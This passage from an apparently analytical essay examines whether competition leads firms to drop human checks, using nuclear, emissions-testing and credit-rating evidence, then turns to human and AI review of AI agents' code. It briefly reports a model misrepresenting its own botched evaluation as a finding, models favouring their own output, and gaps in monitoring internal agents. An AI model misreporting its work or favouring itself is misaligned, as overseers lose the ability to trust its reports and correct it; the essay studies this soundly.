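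A competitor's restraint reduces the danger if its rival slows down in response, but mostly doesn't if the rival would have gone ahead anyway. This may explain why Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals is dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder to slow down together. Teams in a single race use the information to cut safety as far as they need to, whereas firms that keep adjusting to each other can use it to check that their rivals are still holding back.

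Hendrycks accepts that coordination could stop selection, and that companies have some economic reasons to make AI safe, but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them. But selection favours whatever customers, courts and regulators reward, so if an AI's failures are expensive for the company that uses it, a safer one may spread faster. Selection can also be slow. If firms that drop a check grow 2% a year faster than firms that keep it, and each group starts with half the market, the firms that drop it need 35 years to reach two-thirds. Imitation is quicker, since a manager can copy a rival's decision within weeks, but managers copy what seems to work, including useful checks.

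*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, in the gradual disempowerment argument, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is reasonable, because AI development depends on investment, electricity and political order, which a society with failing institutions might not supply. But an interruption isn't very reassuring if it happens only because the economy has collapsed.

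All three arguments also assume that a firm gains by dropping its human checks. But the Chinese lender that brought back its loan officers did so partly because of competition, and they seem to have raised its profits. So we need to know which checks competition removes.

### When a firm keeps a check

Suppose a check costs k a year and prevents a failure that would do total harm D and has a probability p of happening each year. The firm bears a share s of the harm, and the rest is an external cost. The firm saves money by keeping the check if

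s × p × D > k

while society as a whole benefits from it if

p × D > k

Suppose a human check costs $2 million a year (k) and has a 1% chance each year (p) of preventing $500 million of harm (D). It prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth having. A firm that bears 80% of the harm expects to save $4 million and keeps the check, while a firm that bears 20% expects to save only $1 million and drops it. A firm breaks even on the check if it bears 40% of the harm.

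If the check cost $6 million, it wouldn't be worth the money to anyone, and competition should lead to its removal unless it had some other value, such as preserving the influence that Kulveit and colleagues want people to keep. Removal is harmful when k lies between s × p × D and p × D.

A firm without competitors could also drop a worthwhile check, but it could afford to keep one out of caution or conscience. Suppose the check costs $2 million a year. A firm that makes $10 million before that expense can pay for it and stay profitable, but if competition has cut that profit to $1 million, the same check leaves the firm with a $1 million loss.

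Competition can also change s and k. A failure costs the firm more if customers can go elsewhere, which raises s. If the check annoys customers or makes them wait, it drives them to a rival without one, and the lost business adds to k. Competition can therefore favor or discourage the check, depending on what customers notice and want.

Bankruptcy limits how much a firm can lose. A firm worth $100 million can't lose more than that, even if a court holds it responsible for $500 million in damage, so it would drop a human check that a firm worth $400 million would keep. Small firms may therefore undercut large ones by taking risks they couldn't pay for.

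Rare failures also make the value of the check hard to see. With p at 1%, about 90% of the firms that drop the check will see no failure in ten years, and each of them will have saved $20 million. Managers and investors who compare past results will conclude that the check was a waste, and even a firm that would bear the whole loss may copy its apparently successful rivals. Knight Capital may well have looked efficient until its router failed. If p were 20%, only about 11% of the firms would get through ten years without a failure, and the others would soon learn why the check was useful.

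### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

We can test parts of this model in industries where competition has increased or varies by place. Studies of these industries measure accidents and the strictness of inspections, not people reviewing AI, but in each case a firm had to decide how much to spend to prevent harm that would fall partly on others.

Surprisingly, competition doesn't seem to have made US nuclear plants less safe. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. Regulators had let the utilities charge enough to cover their costs, so a utility lost little when a reactor was out of service. An independent company sells its power at the market price and loses that income during an outage. At $40 per megawatt-hour, for example, a one-day outage at a 1,000-megawatt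 reactor costs $960,000 in sales.

Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this with difference-in-differences, comparing the reactors that changed hands with those that regulated utilities kept. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports that the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and that their workers received less radiation. Earlier research by Davis and Wolfram had found that the sold reactors' generation rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so they didn't become safer by running less.

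The size of the improvement is doubtful. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Unsafe events are so rare that a few unusual years can change the result. There is stronger evidence that competition did no obvious damage than that it made reactors safer.

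Hausman thinks the owners improved maintenance because they earned large profits whenever their reactors were running. In the model's terms, s is high for a fault that stops the reactor for a month, but much lower for a catastrophe, because the law limits how much the owner must pay. The data contain no catastrophes, so they can't be used to estimate how competition affects the risk of one. Hausman adds that her explanation relies on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs.

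Competition may have had different effects elsewhere. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) found that the effects of opening electricity markets on reactor reliability varied widely around the world, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. A reliable reactor isn't necessarily a safe one, but the differences suggest that the American result depended on American conditions.

### Inspectors who need customers

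Car emissions tests are closer to human oversight, because the inspector's job is to keep polluting cars off the road. New York State licenses private garages to do the tests and fixes the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. The driver wants to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. With the price fixed, a garage can still attract drivers by making the test easier to pass.

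*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010 and found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing a customer can also mean losing repair work. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, spends over $2,200 a year on service and repairs. The table shows how the pass rate changed with each additional rival within 0.2 miles, adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage, the test year and the neighbourhood.

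| Tests | Change in pass rate per extra rival |
|---|---|
| All | +0.09 points |
| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| At established garages | +0.07 points |
| At garages open for a year or less | +0.29 points |

The average effect is small, but only 7% of cars failed, so roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed got through for each extra rival. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

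Leniency is a better explanation than the possibility that garages cluster where people look after their cars. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbouring garages.

Competition raised pass rates for cars from 2000 or earlier, where cheating was easier, and had almost no effect for newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored faults before the test, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car's computer has had time to check for new ones. The rules let an older car take the test with two of these indicators unset but allow a newer car only one, so the trick is harder to use on newer cars.

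New garages responded most strongly, perhaps because they had few regular customers and could not attract any by cutting the price. About 40% of them stopped testing within a year. But in areas without a nearby rival, new garages were slightly stricter than established ones, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the leniency.

The inspectors kept their jobs because the law required a human check, but competition made that check less effective. Similarly, if a rule required a person to approve an AI's decisions, a company could comply while rewarding reviewers who approve quickly.

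Credit ratings are another case in which the party under inspection often chooses the inspector. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and S&P dominated the industry until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became worse at predicting defaults and corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded.

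This evidence is weaker than the emissions study because Fitch didn't gain customers at random, and may have grown most in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the result with this problem in mind in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, and set out the opposing view that agencies avoid inflating ratings to protect their reputations. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of governments' credit ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have been lenient to win business, and pressure from regulators reduced any such leniency.

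The nuclear and emissions results are consistent if we consider what customers were buying. Accidents interrupted the power that electricity companies sold. Drivers were paying New York's garages for a passing result, which an honest inspection sometimes denied them. Airline passengers want to arrive safely, which should help keep pilots in the cockpit, although few passengers could tell whether a second pilot had made their flight safer.

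### Raising the price of a failure

Governments can make firms keep worthwhile checks either by raising s or by imposing the same check on every competitor.

Liability is the most direct way to raise s, because it makes a firm pay for the harm it does to others. It works badly when the harm exceeds what the firm owns, or when victims can't prove who caused it. Governments sometimes weaken it deliberately. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what US nuclear companies owe after an accident. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the required insurance at about $660 million, which would have covered a tenth of the damage from a $6.6 billion accident.

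Compulsory insurance can help with bankruptcy, and also when failures are too rare for most firms to learn what they cost. An insurer that covered 1,000 firms like those in the example, all without the check, would expect about ten failures a year. It would know that going without the check costs an average of $5 million a year per firm, even if most of its customers had never seen a failure. If it charged firms without the check $5 million more a year, each would save $3 million by spending $2 million on the check.

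But the insurer has to tell a real check from a reviewer who approves everything. It also relies on firms failing separately. If all 1,000 firms used the same faulty AI system and failed at once, the damage would be $500 billion, and the insurer would go bankrupt too.

Licensing requires a firm to show that it is safe before it can operate, so it doesn't depend on making anyone pay afterwards. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that US reactors reported fewer safety incidents if their operating licences had taken longer to review. This is a correlation, and reactors that faced long reviews may have differed in other ways, though the result held when the study controlled for many of those differences.

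Licensing can also keep checks that cost more than they are worth. The American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, argues that federal safety standards have made reactors needlessly expensive, and it blames the liability limits for giving the regulator the power to set those standards (AIER, 2026). Its dislike of regulation is well known, but the problem is real, and it applies to human checks too. A rule that two people must read every mammogram could stay in force after the second reader has stopped helping.

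A rule that applies to all competitors removes the advantage of being the first to drop a check. If ten rivals each have to spend $2 million on the check, none can undercut the others by saving that money, and they can pass much of the cost on to customers. Europe's two-pilot rule works like this for airlines.

Common rules fail when firms can comply only on paper, as Knight Capital did with the market access rule, or when enforcement is uneven. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that the US nuclear regulator disproportionately sends its less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised the staff's scores in emergency training by only 0.3 percentage points, but they estimate that it would save the industry about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue.

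New York's emissions tests suggest that the design of a rule can matter more than punishment. In 2010 the state audited garages nearly 7,000 times, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, yet garages with more competitors were still more lenient with older cars. For newer cars, allowing only one unset indicator instead of two seems to have removed the effect of competition almost entirely.

### Rival states

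These remedies need an authority over all the competitors, and rival states have none. Foreign victims can seldom make a government compensate them for a mistaken strike, and no agency can refuse a country a licence to automate its army. Keeping a check can also put a state at a much greater disadvantage than a firm would face. In a war, e may be close to 1, because losing can be as bad as almost any accident. In Ukraine, jamming so hampered drones that needed a radio link to their pilot that both armies had to change them.

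A treaty acts as a common rule between countries, but each side has to believe that the others are complying. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell whether a weapon's software waits for a person's approval, since an army could change that setting after the inspectors leave.

States may still hold back without a treaty if they think building a technology would harm them too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This is most plausible if each country thinks its own AI would endanger it even if it won the race. It is less plausible for ordinary weapons automation, where the army that removes a human check gets most of the military benefit and civilians elsewhere may suffer most of the harm.

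Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence. The leading country could cooperate by sharing some of its technology with a rival that agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kinds. *IAEA Solution* (2022) shows mathematically that such a bargain can sometimes hold even if neither side can verify the other's compliance, and even where paying the rival to hold back would not work. The rival has something to lose because the leader can stop sharing.

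Whether the bargain is possible depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is. Under some conditions the lead must be neither too small nor too large, so two countries that are nearly level may be unable to strike the bargain. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if teams know each other's capabilities, a winner with a narrow lead also has the least room for safety.

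## Do the same conditions hold for today's AI agents?

The companies racing to build more powerful AI are also handing much of their own work to it. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in October. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. Claude works as an agent, meaning it can plan and carry out a long task by itself, such as building a program or running an experiment.

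In the earlier cases, people improved on a machine when they had information it lacked, had time to act, stayed in practice, and could prevent errors that did much more harm than a false alarm. Employers had more reason to pay for human checks if they bore most of the loss from a failure. People still know and notice things that AI agents miss, but they have less and less time to act on them.

### Work that Epoch AI would send back

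Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the work on every task would have been rejected or revised if a person had submitted it.

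In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer who knew roughly what to expect would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake, much as Citigroup's trader noticed a position in the wrong direction.

Epoch published results for newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's employee standard on any task. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, raising the top score by 17 points in under a month. GPT-6.2 Astra still averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Employers therefore can't tell from benchmark scores how much checking a model needs.

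Epoch found no task ready for automation partly because of how it chooses its tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that leaves out the tasks AI has mastered will keep showing that people are needed, even as the number of tasks that need them shrinks. AI has also improved on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. The share of projects on which AI matched or beat a paid professional rose from 2.5% to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, which has since been superseded, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

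### Judging which research is worth doing

People also seem to be better at choosing what to work on, though the evidence is limited. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score AI-written proposals for experiments, then kept 92 pairs in which one proposal clearly scored higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the higher-scoring proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another researcher. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The margin of error on each model's score is about ten points.

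Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about four of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on same-question pairs, models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question and too little to how good it is.

The researchers' 77% agreement is also a best case. Before they discussed the proposals, their agreement was only 53%. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments they felt strongly about, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues also removed the close calls. A lone researcher skimming an agent's list of proposals is probably a weak check. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the AI were at their best, because the people had only about ten minutes per proposal and the AI used little text to reason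 and couldn't search the web.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals. Instead of asking people for their preferences, it compared the proposals with the papers that people in the field published in 2026. The agents often found the right general direction but fell well short on concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the AI's proposals furthest behind people's on expected success and least behind on presentation. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the published papers had already survived months of work that would have eliminated many bad ideas. But weak proposals that are well presented are still hard for a reviewer in a hurry to judge.

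### More code than anyone can read

Unlike Knight Capital's router, an agent can wait for approval, so a person has time to stop any single change. Reviewers run short of time because there is so much code to read. According to the same Anthropic filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Someone who spent half an hour a day reviewing a colleague's code in 2024 would now need more than 22 hours a day to read the same share with the same care.

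Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which others can review before it joins the project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular open-source projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 16%. People don't review each other's code much either, so these figures alone don't show that human oversight of code is vanishing. The table covers only projects with pull requests from both agents and people.

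| | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone reviewed it, human or AI | 71% | 65% |
| A person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| Only people reviewed it | 6% | 17% |
| Share of people's comments that gave orders to an AI agent | 26% | 2% |

People joined in about equally often, but on AI-written code a quarter of their comments told an agent what to do, such as fix an error or run a test. The other comments include remarks like "thanks", so even these figures overstate how much checking took place. On the other hand, someone may read a change carefully and accept it without commenting.

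When people do comment, they often supply knowledge that the agent lacks. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which most human interventions on agents' code gave guidance, such as explaining a project's conventions or context. This is soft information, like a loan officer's knowledge of a borrower's family. But this advantage may not last as long as the loan officer's, because a team can write its conventions down once for every agent to read.

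*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared human and AI reviewers in 278,790 review conversations. More than 95% of the AI's comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. Human reviewers also asked about testing, tried to understand the change, and shared knowledge. They needed 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for human-written code. Code grew more in length and complexity when programmers adopted an AI reviewer's suggestions than when they adopted a person's, so the next reviewer had more to read.

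None of these studies measured how many serious bugs reviewers stopped or how much good code they wrongly rejected, so we can't put their results into the override rule, but we can still use it to see which costs matter. If a reviewer wrongly rejects an agent's change, the agent can try again within minutes, so L is small. Suppose a wrong rejection costs $5, a missed bug costs $500, and a review takes $25 of an engineer's time. Then about one review in 20 has to catch such a bug to cover the cost of the reviews. Because the engineer's time is the main expense, it makes sense to review fewer changes and choose them carefully.

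Reviewing AI agents' work is getting harder as the models improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models overlook files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that only emerge from combining several sources. A reviewer can spot the weaker models' mistakes at a glance, but may have to redo much of the work to find the details that stronger models miss.

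Reviewers also need skills that many of them learned by writing code themselves. Anthropic's coding experiment suggested that relying on an AI assistant may stop new engineers from learning these skills. Companies still have skilled reviewers because today's senior engineers learned before agents existed, but nobody has shown that engineers who mostly direct agents will become skilled enough to replace them.

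### Who pays for a bad change?

A company that lets an agent write its software pays for most ordinary bugs itself, through outages and repairs, so it has good reason to find out which changes need human review, even if competitors skip that review. But much of the harm from a security hole falls on customers whose data leaks. The harm to outsiders could be larger still if an AI developer relies on agents for safety research and overlooks a flaw in their work, because a dangerous model would harm people who had no dealings with the company.

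In open-source projects, anyone can have an agent write and submit a change with almost no effort, but volunteers then have to read it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) examines this problem. Projects have responded with policies that generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and answer for the result, according to research cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). In projects that adopted such policies, contributors disclosed AI use more often and reviews were more extensive. The policies may not explain this, since the projects may have differed in other ways, but the volunteers had both a reason to demand more human involvement and the power to refuse a change.

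### Companies that hired people back

Ford is the most detailed recent case of a company that automated checks and then added people. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that over about three years, Ford hired, promoted or brought back some 350 veteran engineers to look for likely failures before a part reached the factory floor. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly believed that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product.

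The results look good. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, put the savings from lower warranty and recall costs at "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. Savings of $200 million would come to about $570,000 per engineer. In June 2026, Ford also ranked best among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of problems in new cars, for the first time in 16 years (Illingworth, 2026, *The Work AI Handed Back*).

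However, there is no comparison group, and Ford didn't go back to people alone. In an article on companies that rehire people after replacing them with AI, Bussewitz (2026) reports that Ford's spokesperson told the Associated Press that AI had been an important part of the gains, together with the staff's expertise. Ford also had nearly every condition in its favour. Its engineers had decades of practice and did their work months before a fault could reach a customer, and Ford itself pays for warranty repairs. Many of the engineers were former employees, so Ford, like Norsk Hydro after its cyberattack, was drawing on skills that people had acquired before the automation.

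Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive admitted that using a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far. This is weaker evidence about oversight because staff who answer customers do the work themselves, like the mechanics on Boeing's 777 line, and Klarna could replace them again once a chatbot is good enough.

It is hard to say how common such reversals are. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain, commissioned by SHL, which sells employment tests. In the American half, 19.1% said AI had replaced them and the same employer had later asked them to return. That share of the whole American workforce would be about 30 million people, but Bussewitz describes AI-era job cuts as affecting tens of thousands. Many respondents must have had something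 much milder in mind, such as losing one duty and getting it back.

TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports that in some employer surveys, roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some or regretted the decision. The true figure may be higher, because companies have a motive to hide a reversal. But on these figures most companies did neither, and successful replacements are less newsworthy than reversals.

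The SHL survey is more useful on what a reversal costs. Of those asked about returning, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and 8% would not go back at all. A company that drops a human check to save money may therefore pay more to restore it, if it can get the same people back. This slows the correction that competition should bring.

### Promises and practice

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Because all six rivals made the same commitment, none of them gains an advantage over the others by not having an auditor.

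The commitments are voluntary, though, and cover only those six. The companies will also choose their own auditors, who may be as lenient as New York's garages and will start work before the standards are due.

Microsoft, which isn't one of the six, published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal. It says a model must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than get round the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

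These documents show that companies are willing to announce checks while competing, but not yet that the checks work or that companies will keep them when they become expensive. The measured record is short and mixed. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its internal agents, and the developer then expanded the monitoring. Anthropic, by contrast, has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, though the permission prompts it replaced seem to have been of little use.

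### When the reviewer is another copy

A bank's loan officers make different mistakes and don't all fall ill on the same day, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model. One flaw can then appear in all of their work at once, and they can all lose the model at the same time. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the model off for everyone, according to Towards AI's *TAI #209*. The model had been available for three days, and users had already begun to use it for real work.

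Identical copies also have an advantage, because a developer that finds a flaw can correct it in every copy, whereas a hospital has to retrain its doctors one by one. But someone has to find the flaw first, and the reviewer may also be an AI. In the study by Duma and colleagues, AI alone reviewed 59% of the AI-written pull requests that got any review.

An AI reviewer is cheap enough to read everything, which no human team can do, but it may miss the same things as the AI that did the work. Suppose an agent's code contains 100 serious bugs. A human reviewer who catches 60% of them leaves 40. An AI reviewer that can't recognise 70 of the bugs, because it shares the agent's blind spot, and catches 90% of the other 30 finds 27 and leaves 73. It would still look better than the human in a test on other code.

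Using a model from a different developer should help, but perhaps not enough. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* found that agents from different developers misread company policies in the same ways. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI companies, so it benefits if customers worry about such problems. In Epoch's November test, models showed a related bias, preferring their own output to better human work. If a manager asked such a model to choose between an agent's draft and an employee's, it could confidently recommend the worse one.

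Companies can measure this weakness before relying on an AI reviewer. They can plant known faults in an agent's work, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends for human reviewers, and give the same work to a person and to the AI. The faults that only the person finds show what the company would miss if it left the review to AI.
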